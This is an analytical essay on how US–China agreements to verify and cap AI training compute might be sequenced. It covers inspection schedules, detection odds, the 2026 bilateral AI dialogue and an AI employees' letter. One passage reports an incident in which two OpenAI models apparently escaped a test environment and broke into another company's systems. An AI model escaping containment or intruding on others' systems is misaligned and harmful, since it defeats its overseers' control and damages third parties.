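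SALT I used much the same order, starting with a freeze that satellites could check and leaving the harder questions for later. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they cannot show what a chip is computing. From above, a data centre training a new model may look much like one serving customers. Existing methods are better at confirming that a site has shut down, because a closed site stops drawing power and giving off heat. An interim deal based on these methods might therefore have to close some data centres completely, even though a more precise rule would do less economic damage.

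A rushed inspection could also reveal more than a planned one, since nobody would have had time to decide what inspectors needed to see. After the three months, the side that had gained from the pause would want to extend it, while the other would want to stop. Supporters of this order regard ending the deal safely as an unsolved problem.

I think it is clearly better to start with restraint when a danger is only weeks away, because the disclosure stages would not finish in time. But if a limit is meant to last several years, starting with restraint only postpones the argument over inspection.

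### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring could make a lasting agreement harder, contrary to what both plans assume. He considers a fairly modest agreement, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let it be monitored. To check compliance, inspectors would want records of how many chips a country has, how it connects them and how it uses them. AI systems can search such records for secrets as well as for signs of an illegal run. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is.

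In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a better tool can lower both the minimum access that inspectors need and the maximum that the inspected country can safely allow. Suppose inspectors need 30 percent of a data centre's records to be sure of catching a banned run, and the owner can safely show them up to 40 percent, so a deal is possible. A new AI tool lets inspectors find the same evidence in only 20 percent of the records. If it also lets them work out the owner's secrets from anything over 15 percent, a deal is no longer possible, even though monitoring has improved.

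Information a government has already handed over also becomes more revealing as AI improves. A government that shares records in 2027 has to consider what its rival might learn from them using the AI systems of 2030. This is a particular problem for the second stage of Scher and colleagues' sequence, because the yearly disclosures would accumulate before any limit existed.

Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A government that fears spying will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Something similar happened in the nuclear test ban talks. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Doing this in secret would have been difficult, but opponents of a ban argued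 that the mere possibility made the treaty impossible to verify.

Under this argument, better monitoring could prevent a deal, but it is unclear how likely this is because nobody has measured how fast the two limits are changing. Better AI will also help governments learn secrets from satellite images, job advertisements and published research. As rivals find out more this way, a government protects less by refusing to share its records.

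Daley proposes several remedies:

- **Filtering.** Monitoring equipment should report whether a data centre is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to see what the equipment collected, what inspectors kept and whom they told. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.
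- **Tests of doubtful claims.** The two sides should agree in advance which methods of cheating they will test, and have independent experts repeat the results. It would then be harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever a deal was close.
- **Joint trials.** Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods for the nuclear test ban. Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI, which could begin unofficially.
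- **Fast responses.** Finding an illegal run is of little use after someone has copied the finished model. Inspectors should monitor runs while they are under way and be able to challenge suspicious activity quickly. Penalties could begin with extra inspections and rise to a loss of market access.

He expects these measures to slow the cycle of fear and suspicion without ending it. They also depend on both countries wanting to avoid surprises. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

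If Daley is right, the joint trials should come before the confidential disclosures, which would reverse part of Scher and colleagues' order. The two countries could hold the trials at a site that contains no sensitive information. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government and industry set up test hardware and build a data centre designed for verification. If Chinese experts could use such a site, both sides could find out what information the equipment leaked before installing it anywhere sensitive.

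AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, offers some support for starting with light checks. It finds from arms control data that verification tied to the level of risk is most feasible when an agreement relies more on having many compliance measures than on intrusive inspections.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is an illustration, and no government or researcher has proposed it. It pairs each increase in access with a new limit, so that neither side has to reveal everything before its rival accepts any restraint. Suppose the leader has 100 units of chips and the follower has 20, and each has 20 large data centres.

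| Start | New access | New restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Each side declares its total chips and how many large data centres it has in each region | Neither adds more than 5 units of chips per quarter |
| Month 3 | Each side picks 3 of its rival's 20 sites, where inspectors count chips and read records of their use | No training run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Month 6 | Jointly tested monitoring equipment goes into 10 sites | Limit falls to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
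| Month 9 | The equipment goes into all 20 sites, and inspectors may visit suspected hidden ones | Limit falls to 10^25 FLOP |
| Month 12 | A joint technical panel reports on compliance | The two sides review the limit |

Each step begins on its scheduled date without a new vote. If one side falls behind, the other may pause but may not reverse the steps it has already taken. As in the American zonal plan of 1962, a country reveals a site's exact location only after its rival has picked that site.

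The early inspections would not catch much. If someone hides an illegal run in one declared data centre, inspectors who pick three sites at random have a 15 percent chance of finding it. A country that expects to gain $G$ by cheating successfully and to lose $L$ if caught has no reason to cheat when

$$pL \ge (1-p)G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection. At 15 percent, the loss has to be at least 5.7 times the gain. At 50 percent, the chance from month 6, it only has to equal the gain. The first training limit should therefore be one that neither side is very eager to break. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so that limit would be close to a freeze.

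The two sides would also give up different things at different times under the schedule. In the example used earlier, the leader planned to add 12.5 units of chips a quarter and the follower 5. The cap would therefore reduce the leader's additions by 7.5 units in the first three months and leave the follower's unchanged. But the leader could buy the missing chips later, whereas China, as the follower, could not take back its declaration. China would probably want the United States to promise not to use the declaration to hunt for smuggled chips.

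From month 6 the United States would have more to fear, because monitoring equipment that recorded how American companies train their models could help China catch up. American companies would probably learn less from Chinese methods. The United States would probably be better placed if the process stopped in the first six months, but China might be if it stopped later and the equipment had leaked American methods. That is a reason to keep the steps small and close together, though the advantage would shift at some point on any schedule.

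Better methods would offset much of the cut. For each limit, the table shows how much training compute would be needed to get the same results with the methods available at the start.

| Date | Limit in FLOP | Value if methods improve threefold a year | Value if they improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Month 6 | 3 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
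| Month 9 | 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Month 12 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

With tenfold improvement, developers could after a year train models as capable as those they could train under the first limit. Both countries would have opened all their large data centres in exchange for a temporary reduction. To make the reduction last, the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too.

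The schedule's most serious weakness is hidden chips. Inspectors could not visit suspected undeclared sites until month 9, which leaves time to set up a secret cluster. Allowing these visits from the start would require the two countries to accept the most intrusive inspections before limiting any training. No ordering avoids both problems. A compromise might allow each side two such visits from month 3, which would at least make hiding chips riskier.

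The schedule also gives both sides little reason to keep complying after month 12, when neither has a further step to withhold. The two countries could save a benefit for that date, such as shared use of computing clusters for medical research, and make it depend on continued compliance.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are still far from any such exchange. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue in Beijing the following month.

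China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he left export controls on chips out of the proposal. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

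Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same article, from November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

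Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

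These steps cover parts of the first two stages in Scher and colleagues' sequence. The presidents have made a statement about military uses and agreed on a channel for alerts. They have not announced any declarations of data centres, advance notice of training runs or limits on training. Neither side has therefore risked much, although the alert channel could cause a small dispute over who reports first. The first government to report an incident would reveal a failure in one of its country's models without knowing whether the other government would ever do the same.

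### Advice to keep the talks modest

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical advice. Experts would discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and serious errors by AI systems, and share ways to test for them. They adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, under which neither country makes its precautions depend on the other's. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a policy each would have kept whatever the other did.

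MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former American official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments agree on red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, after the talks have built some trust.

Parallel action avoids disputes over who goes first because no step depends on another. For the same reason, it is unlikely to produce restraint that a country would not choose on its own. It suits software testing, which protects a country whether or not its rival does the same, but not a training limit, because a country that observed one could lose its lead if its rival ignored it.

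MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, would keep export controls out of the safety talks. This separation is sensible for an exchange of technical advice, since a dispute over chips could easily end the exchange. It would be harder to maintain under a schedule that capped each side's computing capacity, because the United States could change the balance at any time by tightening its controls, and China could reasonably call that a breach of the agreement.

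Even modest talks reveal information about the participants. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. The officials were arguing for American support of the dialogue, but the same insight gives Chinese officials reason to be careful in the talks.

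A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opposes arms control for AI altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that governments cannot count and cap like a weapon, and that China, which is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, would gain by slowing everyone else down. The difficulty of finding a stable unit to count supports the first argument. The second is strongest against a deal in which only the United States slows down, and weaker against one that limits both countries and lets each check the other.

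### The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

Companies face a similar sequencing dispute. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI research done by AI systems.

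The AI workers' letter described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan links the letter to an incident earlier that month, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals might take its place. They said companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could show everyone was slowing down together.

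The letter therefore puts verification first and leaves the decision about restraint for later. That made it easier to sign, since supporters did not have to agree on when to slow down or by how much. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for faster action, calling on companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

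The Institute for Progress proposes setting a threshold for AI-run research in advance. If research passed it, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses for existing models. The institute also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement would be possible if the danger grew.

The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, partly to give the United States more time and leverage. The controls may make sense to Washington, but they would make China's first step harder, because Beijing would be preparing to show its data centres to a government that was trying to limit the chips in them.
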